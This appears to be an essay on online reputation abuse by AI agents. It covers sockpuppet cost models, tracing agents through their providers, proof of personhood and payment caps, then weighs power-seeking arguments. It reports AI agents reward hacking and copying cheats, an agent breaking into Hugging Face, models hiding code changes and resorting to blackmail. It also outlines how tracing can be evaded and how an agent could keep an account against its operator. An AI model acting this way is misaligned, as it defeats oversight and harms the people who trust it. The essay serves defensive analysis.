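Suppose an AI agent uses 20,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word) per edit, at $1 per million tokens. Both figures are assumptions, and prices differ a lot between models. Each edit would then cost 2 cents, which lowers the low estimate to $29 for 1,429 edits and the high estimate to $440 for 22,000. Both estimates assume a person spends two minutes on each edit, which costs 33 cents at the same wage, so the agent would remain cheaper until the price reached about $17 per million tokens.

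The other terms need assumptions too. Suppose a separate phone number and connection cost $5 a month for two years. Suppose also that the operator has a 50% chance of losing $5,000, perhaps because a client demands a refund or a regulator imposes a fine. Using the high estimate for labour, the costs are:

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labour | $7,000 | $440 |
| Identity and infrastructure | $120 | $120 |
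| Expected loss if caught | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| **Total** | **$9,620** | **$3,060** |

Labour falls from 73% of the total to 14%, while the expected loss rises from 26% to 82%. With the 48-hour estimate, the total falls only from $3,100 to about $2,650, so labour was never the main obstacle if that estimate is more accurate.

The result depends heavily on what the operator has to lose. An anonymous hobbyist with no client may lose only the account, in which case the agent cuts the total from $7,120 to $560. Signals that lead to a real person or business therefore become more important as labour gets cheaper, because they make *F* large. Links between accounts can also raise *F*, since an operator whose ten accounts are connected may lose all ten when one is caught.

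The model leaves out the two-year wait, but cheap labour makes it much more affordable to prepare many accounts during the same two years.

### Tracing agents through their AI providers

Many capable agents run on models hosted by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so each of these agents has a customer account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find that account. This is hard because a website's operator can see what an agent does there but not which customer is using the model, while the AI company has the customer's logs but can't see what the agent does elsewhere.

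During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity, but it became clear who was responsible only when the two investigations connected.

The proposed method, which the researchers first released in May 2026, works in four steps:

1. An authorised investigator puts a marker in something the agent will read, such as a distinctive reference number in a message.
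2. The investigator records when the agent read it.
3. AI companies search their logs from around that time for the marker.
4. The company that finds it identifies the session and the customer's account.

Exact codes work well if the operator isn't trying to avoid tracing. In the tests, the search recovered every code the researchers had put into a conversation. For less cooperative operators, the researchers use combinations of ordinary features, such as a way of speaking. The investigator secretly picks five features from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations, and writes messages that contain them. The AI company then looks for sessions with at least three of the five.

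This method traced 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 sessions were active, the search would return about 150 wrong ones along with the right one. A stricter version, which uses nine features and requires at least six to match, would return about 20 wrong sessions but find the right one only 79% of the time. Either version could narrow an investigation, but neither would justify closing a customer's account without further checks.

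The method is less reliable against operators who resist it. When the operator knew the list of features and tried to remove them, the first version traced only 19% of conversations, though it still traced 94% in a similar test on web pages. In a version with nine features, removing them also stripped more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages the agent needed to read.

To detect sockpuppets, an investigator could mark several suspicious accounts separately and check whether they lead to the same customer. Chocron and colleagues didn't test this, but a repeated match would be much better evidence of a common operator than similar writing. The method wouldn't work on operators who run downloaded models on their own computers, as those behind the Iranian and Chinese influence campaigns did. It would also let outsiders request searches of private conversations, so the researchers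 want to restrict it to authorised bodies and keep a record of every request.

### Rings with no common operator

The voting rings documented so far had either one operator or several people who agreed to cooperate. AI agents could perhaps form something similar without agreeing to, if they copied dishonest methods from one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of copying, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code couldn't pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent could only fail the test or report it.

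When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the results then cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents helped more, but mainly before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

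Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

Whether agents copied cheats depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model, and none of those agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

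These experiments make one route to voting rings plausible, in which an agent discovers a trick that raises its score, and agents with other owners see from the public score that it worked and copy it. On Moltbook, an agent has already published code for exploiting the voting system. But the experiments don't show that agents would form voting rings, because the agents weren't rating one another and they faced a test that no honest solution could pass.

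Similar copying has happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a way to make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

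It's harder to measure how much such contact causes cheating in real groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses another group of agents, which shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of the apparent spread may have come from agents that were inclined to cheat anyway.

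If agents with different owners started voting for one another, a site might find accounts that act in lockstep and are densely linked but share no funding, device or owner. The site could still reasonably cancel the votes, as Stack Overflow does with rings of friends.

### Proof of personhood

Another approach is to limit how many accounts one person can have, whether a person or an AI operates them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. Like Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, the credential gives its holder a separate pseudonym on each site, and even the issuer can't trace these pseudonyms. The credentials rely on AI being unable to pass convincingly as a person offline or break advanced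 cryptography.

A credential doesn't stop its holder from using an agent to write every post. Adler and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents. If an agent like MJ Rathbun attacked someone, the site could suspend the person behind it without learning their name. A limit of one account per person would have stopped a small research team from running 13 accounts on Reddit, unless the team had borrowed other people's credentials.

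The main weakness of proof of personhood is that people can borrow or rent credentials. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how this happened on Idena, a blockchain that aimed to give every person one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles at the same time. This meets one of Douceur's conditions for stopping Sybil attacks, and it kept bots out during the period studied.

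Organisers began paying real people to solve Idena's puzzles and hand over control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both own its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

Idena paid its members as little as $2 to $14 each period, which gives a rough idea of what renting might cost. At those rates, paying someone every three weeks would cost about $35 to $243 a year. That is more than a hundred times the price of an American phone verification, but still affordable for a business that wants a few dozen accounts. Renting may also have been unusually attractive on Idena because the organisers could collect the rewards, whereas most websites don't pay people just for having an account.

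Later designs try to limit what a person can rent out. In Porcelli's proposal, people prove to an issuer that they hold a government identity credential and receive a fixed number of anonymous tokens. Each token lets them open one session on a site. The number of separate visitors, *N*, that one person can appear to be on a site during a set period is then

N ≤ Σ k_i,

where k_i is the number of tokens that issuer *i* allows each person. With one issuer and a limit of one token, anyone who rented out their token would lose their own access to the site for that period.

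That limit depends on the issuer recognising repeat applicants. European Union countries must offer digital identity wallets by December 2026, but the current specifications let a person have several pseudonyms with the same issuer, so they don't yet enforce the limit. Porcelli's system also can't distinguish a token that someone has rented out from one they have given to their own assistant.

World, a private project, identifies people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb, and says it has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026 it announced tools for banks and for verifying AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). World can also check a user's face on their phone (*BioBind*, 2026). This should make it harder to sell a credential outright, but a willing person could still pass the check for a customer, much as Idena's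 members solved puzzles for their organisers.

These systems also exclude people. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Government credentials exclude the around 850 million people who have no official identity document. Adler and colleagues think the harm would be smaller if sites used credentials only for optional features.

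Privacy depends partly on who issues the credentials. In Porcelli's design, nobody can use the tokens to see what a person reads. But a government that ran the issuer would know who had collected tokens, and could stop a critic from getting more by revoking their identity credential. Even if the cryptography works, people who fear their government may not trust the system enough to speak freely.

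Proof of personhood would probably make large sockpuppet networks more expensive. It would do little about a voting ring of real friends or a single account that someone patiently builds up, like Jia Tan's.

### What defenders gain from AI

Defenders have AI agents too, which will probably help them most with investigations. An agent could routinely compare Wikipedia editions, as Grnrchst did by hand, including those in languages that few volunteers can read.

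The operator still has one cost advantage, because it pays only for the fake account, while the site has to check honest accounts as well. At 2 cents an edit, it would cost $440 for an agent to read all 22,000 of Eostrix's edits, the same as to write them. But if one account in 100 is fake and all have equally long records, the site would spend $44,000 for each fake account it examined. It would need cheaper signals, such as shared links or payments, to decide which accounts to read closely.

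More checking also means more false accusations, because most accounts are honest. Someone would still have to examine each flagged case or hear the appeals.

An AI investigator also needs evidence. Even a very good reader would have found little in the Zurich accounts' comments to connect the accounts, but Reddit could also look at logins, votes and network addresses. AI will therefore probably help large sites more than volunteers and outside researchers, who can see only what the accounts do in public.

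## Whether accumulated reputation can become a means to power

The people behind most of the accounts described so far wanted something ordinary, such as fees for Wikipedia articles or a better place in Amazon's search results. Some AI researchers worry that an agent might gather influence because influence would help with whatever it was trying to do. They call this power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, access or influence because these help with almost any later goal. Applied to online reputation, the argument has four steps:

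1. Reputation gives an account privileges.
2. Those privileges help with many different goals.
3. An agent that pursues long-term goals therefore has a reason to gather reputation, whatever its goals are.
4. The agent could then keep that reputation and use it against the wishes of its operator or the public.

Documented cases already support the first half of this claim. Jia Tan's good record led to control over XZ Utils releases, which would have been useful for spying, sabotage or simply making compression faster. The second half rests on a theory that philosophers and computer scientists developed with much more capable AI systems in mind, and they disagree about how much can be concluded from it.

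### Why an agent might seek power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that a system will have unless somebody counteracts them. A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), applies this to others' resources, which a system would have reason to obtain by trade, manipulation or theft.

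*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand (the orthogonality thesis). It also argues that agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, keeping their final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).

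Reputation isn't on that list, but Bostrom does discuss trust. An agent might miss out on good deals if partners couldn't rely on it to keep its agreements, so it could have a reason to become trustworthy, or at least to appear trustworthy.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds a longer argument on the same foundation. It argues that by 2070 it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. It also argues that building agents with the right objectives will be much harder than building flawed ones that still look attractive to use. According to the argument, some of the flawed agents will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control altogether, and that loss of control will be an existential catastrophe.

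The argument about reputation requires much less than this, since a single misused account on an important software project would be enough to do serious damage.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuition with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

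They define the power an agent has in state *s* as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it always makes the best choice. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

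Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can choose freely between two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With *n* states to choose from, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). An eleventh state therefore raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.92, so by this measure an agent that already has many privileges gains little from one more.

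According to the theorem, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions under certain symmetries. "Most" here means most ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent without a reputation can only comment on a project, while an agent with one can go on to either review code or merge it. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these activities. Commenting has the highest reward in two of them, and reviewing or merging does in the other four, so earning a reputation is the better choice twice as often as not earning one.

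The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their situation. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to a much wider range of decision-making procedures in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

More important here, the theorem counts every shuffling of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good rewards. It also covers keeping options open, which needn't harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

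### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one because it takes a long time and they are likely to fail. An agent told to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible would take longer if it gathered resources first.

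Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a one-off choice between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options, or a series of choices, it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or power in the ordinary sense.

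One of these biases favours building a reputation, because a trusted account gives its holder more choices later. Another counts against it, because the attempt leaves a lot to chance. For example, the Lourdes account's first request to become a Wikipedia administrator failed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, out of concern for other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't show this.

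Thorstad also replies to the theorem with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single state that represents being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that seems absurd because the sheep are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what an agent would do. The same problem affects reputation, because a site could hand out a thousand decorative badges that would count as a thousand options without giving anyone a reason to want them.

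Thorstad argues that shuffling rewards is of little use for predicting how a trained agent will turn out. Someone who helps an old lady across the road was not close to becoming a person who robs her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others.

I find this persuasive as a criticism of the theorem, but less so as reassurance about real agents. As evidence that language models understand morality, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it said no. But an agent can give the right answer in conversation and still act badly during a long task. In Vaid's experiments, many agents cheated even though their instructions forbade it.

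Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents that maximise expected utility in a branching series of choices and concludes that power is useful for most final goals. But this often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether being a Wikipedia administrator gives an agent more power than having commit access to a compression library depends on what the agent wants to do.

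Tarsney finds the theory more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. No website's reputation system offers anything like that, so the theory is least predictive about the kind of power this argument concerns. It still gives some reason to expect agents with long-term goals to value a good record if building one takes little effort, though an agent whose job ends in an hour has almost no reason to do so.

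### How good a resource is reputation?

Whether reputation is worth gathering also depends on what its holder can do with it.

Accumulated reputation can often be turned into access or money, but the amounts vary widely. Tan's record led to control of software releases, while Swanson's excellent eBay record added about 8% to the price of a postcard. The Orangemoody operators charged clients several hundred pounds by claiming to be trusted editors, though many of them probably weren't. Among agents on the Base blockchain whose income researchers could trace, the median had earned $0.70.

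Online reputation can last for years. Points on Stack Overflow can keep growing for years without further work, and Wifione, who became a Wikipedia administrator in 2010, kept the position until early 2015. Bought popularity fades faster. On both China's App Store and GitHub, the initial boost from fake popularity turned into a slight disadvantage within a few months.

People can transfer or pool online reputation. Most sites tie a record to one account, but anyone with the password can use that account, and vendors openly sell old ones. Under ERC-8004, owners can sell an agent's identity with its ratings attached. Several trusted accounts can also do more together than separately. On Croatian Wikipedia, for example, administrators appointed and protected one another.

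A record on one site can impress people on another, too. Kai Gritun's email to a maintainer cited changes that a different project had accepted.

Whether accumulated reputation becomes power depends partly on whether someone can take it away in time. Stack Overflow cancels suspicious votes every day, usually before they do much harm. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee blocked Eostrix days before the account would probably have become an administrator, but it acted against Wifione years too late for students who had already paid for worthless degrees. No single company can delete a false rating on a public blockchain.

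Reputation is fairly useful when it leads to control over something other people depend on. Otherwise it mostly attracts attention.

An AI agent has the additional problem that its operator usually holds the passwords and can switch it off. To keep a reputation against the operator's wishes, the agent would need its own copy of the login details and somewhere else to run. No agent in the documented cases is known to have arranged this.

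### Whose aim does the reputation serve?

Examples of people using agents to gain standing are easy to find. The Zurich researchers ran accounts that earned more than 10,000 karma on Reddit, and Iran's operators had agents build a network with nearly 80,000 followers. In both cases people chose the purpose, and nothing suggests that the agents wanted the audience for themselves.

Agents can also gain standing as a side effect of their work. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and blog about it. Every accepted fix would have improved the account's record, whether or not anyone cared. Kai Gritun may be another example, though its operator could equally have wanted the record from the start. I expect this to become common, because any agent that does useful work in public under one name will build a reputation.

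An agent's reputation matters even if the agent does not plan to exploit it. Someone could steal or buy the account, or the operator could replace the agent with a different model. People who trusted the account would then be relying on the record of a system that no longer runs it.

None of the documented cases clearly shows an agent that sought reputation for an aim of its own. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh comes closest, since it could have pressured a maintainer who had rejected the agent's code. But the agent's operator had given it the task of getting code accepted, and may have been involved in the attack.

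Evidence from AI companies shows that models sometimes go beyond what people want, usually while still trying to finish their task. Anthropic assessed several incidents in which its Claude models had taken misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models never pursued anything other than the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. An agent that was quietly building up influence would not behave this way.

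In the same assessment, however, Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. An agent could similarly misuse a trusted account without any long-term plan, by continuing an assigned task when it should have stopped.

Models have also acted on motives that nobody assigned to them. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents case studies in which a model acted against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. The behaviours it describes include altering records and hiding a code change. Anthropic's earlier work found that models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios, though the company has since reported substantial progress against this behaviour.

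These findings make it more plausible that an agent could have a goal its operator doesn't share. They don't show an agent earning strangers' trust to achieve such a goal, which would take much longer and require the agent to keep that goal across many separate sessions.

Such an agent would also be hard to recognise, because its early record would look like Kai Gritun's, full of useful changes and polite messages. It would be better evidence if an agent kept building its record after its task had ended, did so under many different instructions, or kept login details its operator had told it to delete. The operator and the company that hosts the model could look for this in their logs, but the people running a website would see only a helpful contributor.

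### Slow, local and revocable

Reputation takes a long time to earn, most of it is useful on only one site, and the site can take it away. These are good reasons to think that an agent seeking power would try other methods first. Stealing a maintainer's password, for example, would be much quicker than spending two years becoming a maintainer.

The time it takes to build a reputation is a weaker obstacle for software, because an agent can prepare many accounts at the same time. On Reddit, 13 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts survived. If each new account had the same chance, independently of the others, an operator who started with five would have about a 91% chance of keeping at least one. The real figure could be lower, since a site that catches one account may find others through it.

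A reputation's limit to one site matters less when the account controls software as widely used as XZ Utils. Revoking a reputation works only if somebody notices the misuse before the damage is permanent. Misuse is hard to hide forever, but sites often discover it too late. GitHub can delete a repository, for example, but that doesn't return cryptocurrency its code has already stolen.

A deeper problem is that reputation gives its holder only an instrumental reason to behave. Bostrom warns against relying on reasons of this kind, because an agent that cooperates while cooperation pays could turn on people as soon as it doesn't. A rough calculation shows when that would happen. If a good record brings in *v* a month, and its holder values each month's income at δ times that of the month before, the record is worth

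v/(1 − δ).

With *v* at $100 and δ at 0.99, this comes to $10,000. A holder who cares only about money and is certain to lose the account by cheating will stay honest unless a single act of cheating would bring in more than $10,000. If the chance of getting caught is only 50%, the threshold falls to $5,000.

A good record is a weaker guarantee of honesty when the trusted account can do more in one step. Reputation works well on eBay, where a dealer has little to gain from cheating someone over a $15 postcard. It worked badly for XZ Utils, where maintaining the software was unpaid and a backdoor into Linux machines could have been worth a lot of money.

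### Limiting what reputation can buy

Sites can limit the power that an account gains through reputation. The simplest way is to require a second person's approval for dangerous actions, such as publishing a release or giving someone else administrator powers. This would stop a trusted account from taking those actions alone, whether a person or an AI agent ran it.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person is independent. On Croatian Wikipedia, the people who should have checked one another were friends, and one operator could control both accounts. Approval by another AI agent may add little if both agents run on the same model, since they might make the same mistakes. Small projects also may not have a second person to ask.

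A delay can help when no second reviewer is available. Debian and Fedora put new software into development and testing editions first, and Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor while it was still in those editions. The delay helped only by giving someone time to notice the backdoor.

Rights can also expire unless people renew them. This would remove rights from forgotten accounts, which someone might otherwise buy or steal, and give a community a regular chance to reconsider a bad appointment. It would do less to stop a patient operator. Tan had commit access for about 14 months before publishing the backdoor, so an annual renewal would have come up once, and Lasse Collin would almost certainly have approved it. An AI agent could easily keep an account active enough to qualify for renewal.

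### AgentValve's cap on payments

*AgentValve* proposes a stricter limit for markets in which AI agents pay one another. The system records how much money each agent is prepared to risk on each of the others, instead of giving each seller one public score. These amounts form a network of links. A payment goes through only if one chain of links from the buyer to the seller, or several chains combined, has enough unused capacity to cover it.

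The system reserves that capacity while the job is under way, so that two payments can't rely on the same trust. What happens next depends on the buyer's verdict:

- After good feedback, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, equal to the payment.
- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, it releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- After bad feedback, it removes the capacity permanently.

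Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest one with $10. Every chain from an honest buyer to the dishonest agent, or to any of its sockpuppets, has to pass through one of those two links. The honest agents together can therefore have at most $20 at risk. The dishonest agent can create 10,000 sockpuppets that all trust one another with $1,000, and the limit remains $20. In symbols,

F ≤ Σ c(e),

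where *F* is the most that honest agents could lose at that moment and c(e) is the capacity of each link *e* from an honest agent to a dishonest one. This avoids the weakness Douceur found in vouching, because accepted sockpuppets can't increase the total by vouching for more.

New sellers need a first link, which they can buy from designated trusted agents for a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity they receive. Ten sockpuppets with $10 links each would therefore cost $100. The system also limits how much dishonest buyers can sabotage honest agents, whose links they might destroy by leaving bad feedback. If no chain may have more than six links, such a buyer can destroy at most $5 of capacity between honest agents for every $1 it pays them. Refunds could make the attack cheaper than this.

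In tests with up to 10,000 sockpuppets, the amount at risk stayed at AgentValve's limit. Under two simpler rules, which based payments on the number or value of an agent's good reviews, it grew in proportion to the number of sockpuppets. The difference isn't very surprising, because the limit follows from AgentValve's design and the simpler rules had none.

AgentValve was tested on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Even with the loosest settings, only half of 100 attempted payments went through. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links, 99% of payments succeeded when the system could split each one between two chains of up to eight links. AgentValve would probably work much better in a large, busy market than in the small one that exists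 now.

Approving a payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices. That is reasonable for a $50 job but far too much for the tiny payments many agents make today.

The cap limits losses at any one moment but not the total over time. An agent that completes 100 honest $10 jobs for different buyers could gain another $1,000 of capacity and then cheat all of those buyers. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the capacity, and the seller can cheat again. The scheme also depends on the designated agents being honest, so somebody still has to choose them well.

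Under AgentValve, an agent could therefore still behave well until it had something worth stealing, and then steal it. AgentValve would limit the theft to the amount that honest agents had chosen to risk, which most reputation systems can't do.

SumUp, an earlier system that the *AgentValve* paper describes, limits the influence of votes in a similar way, and a site could also restrict how many users a new administrator may block in a day. Other privileges are harder to cap. One software release can reach millions of computers, and a site can't approve just a fraction of it, so it has to rely on independent review and a delay long enough for someone to find the problem.
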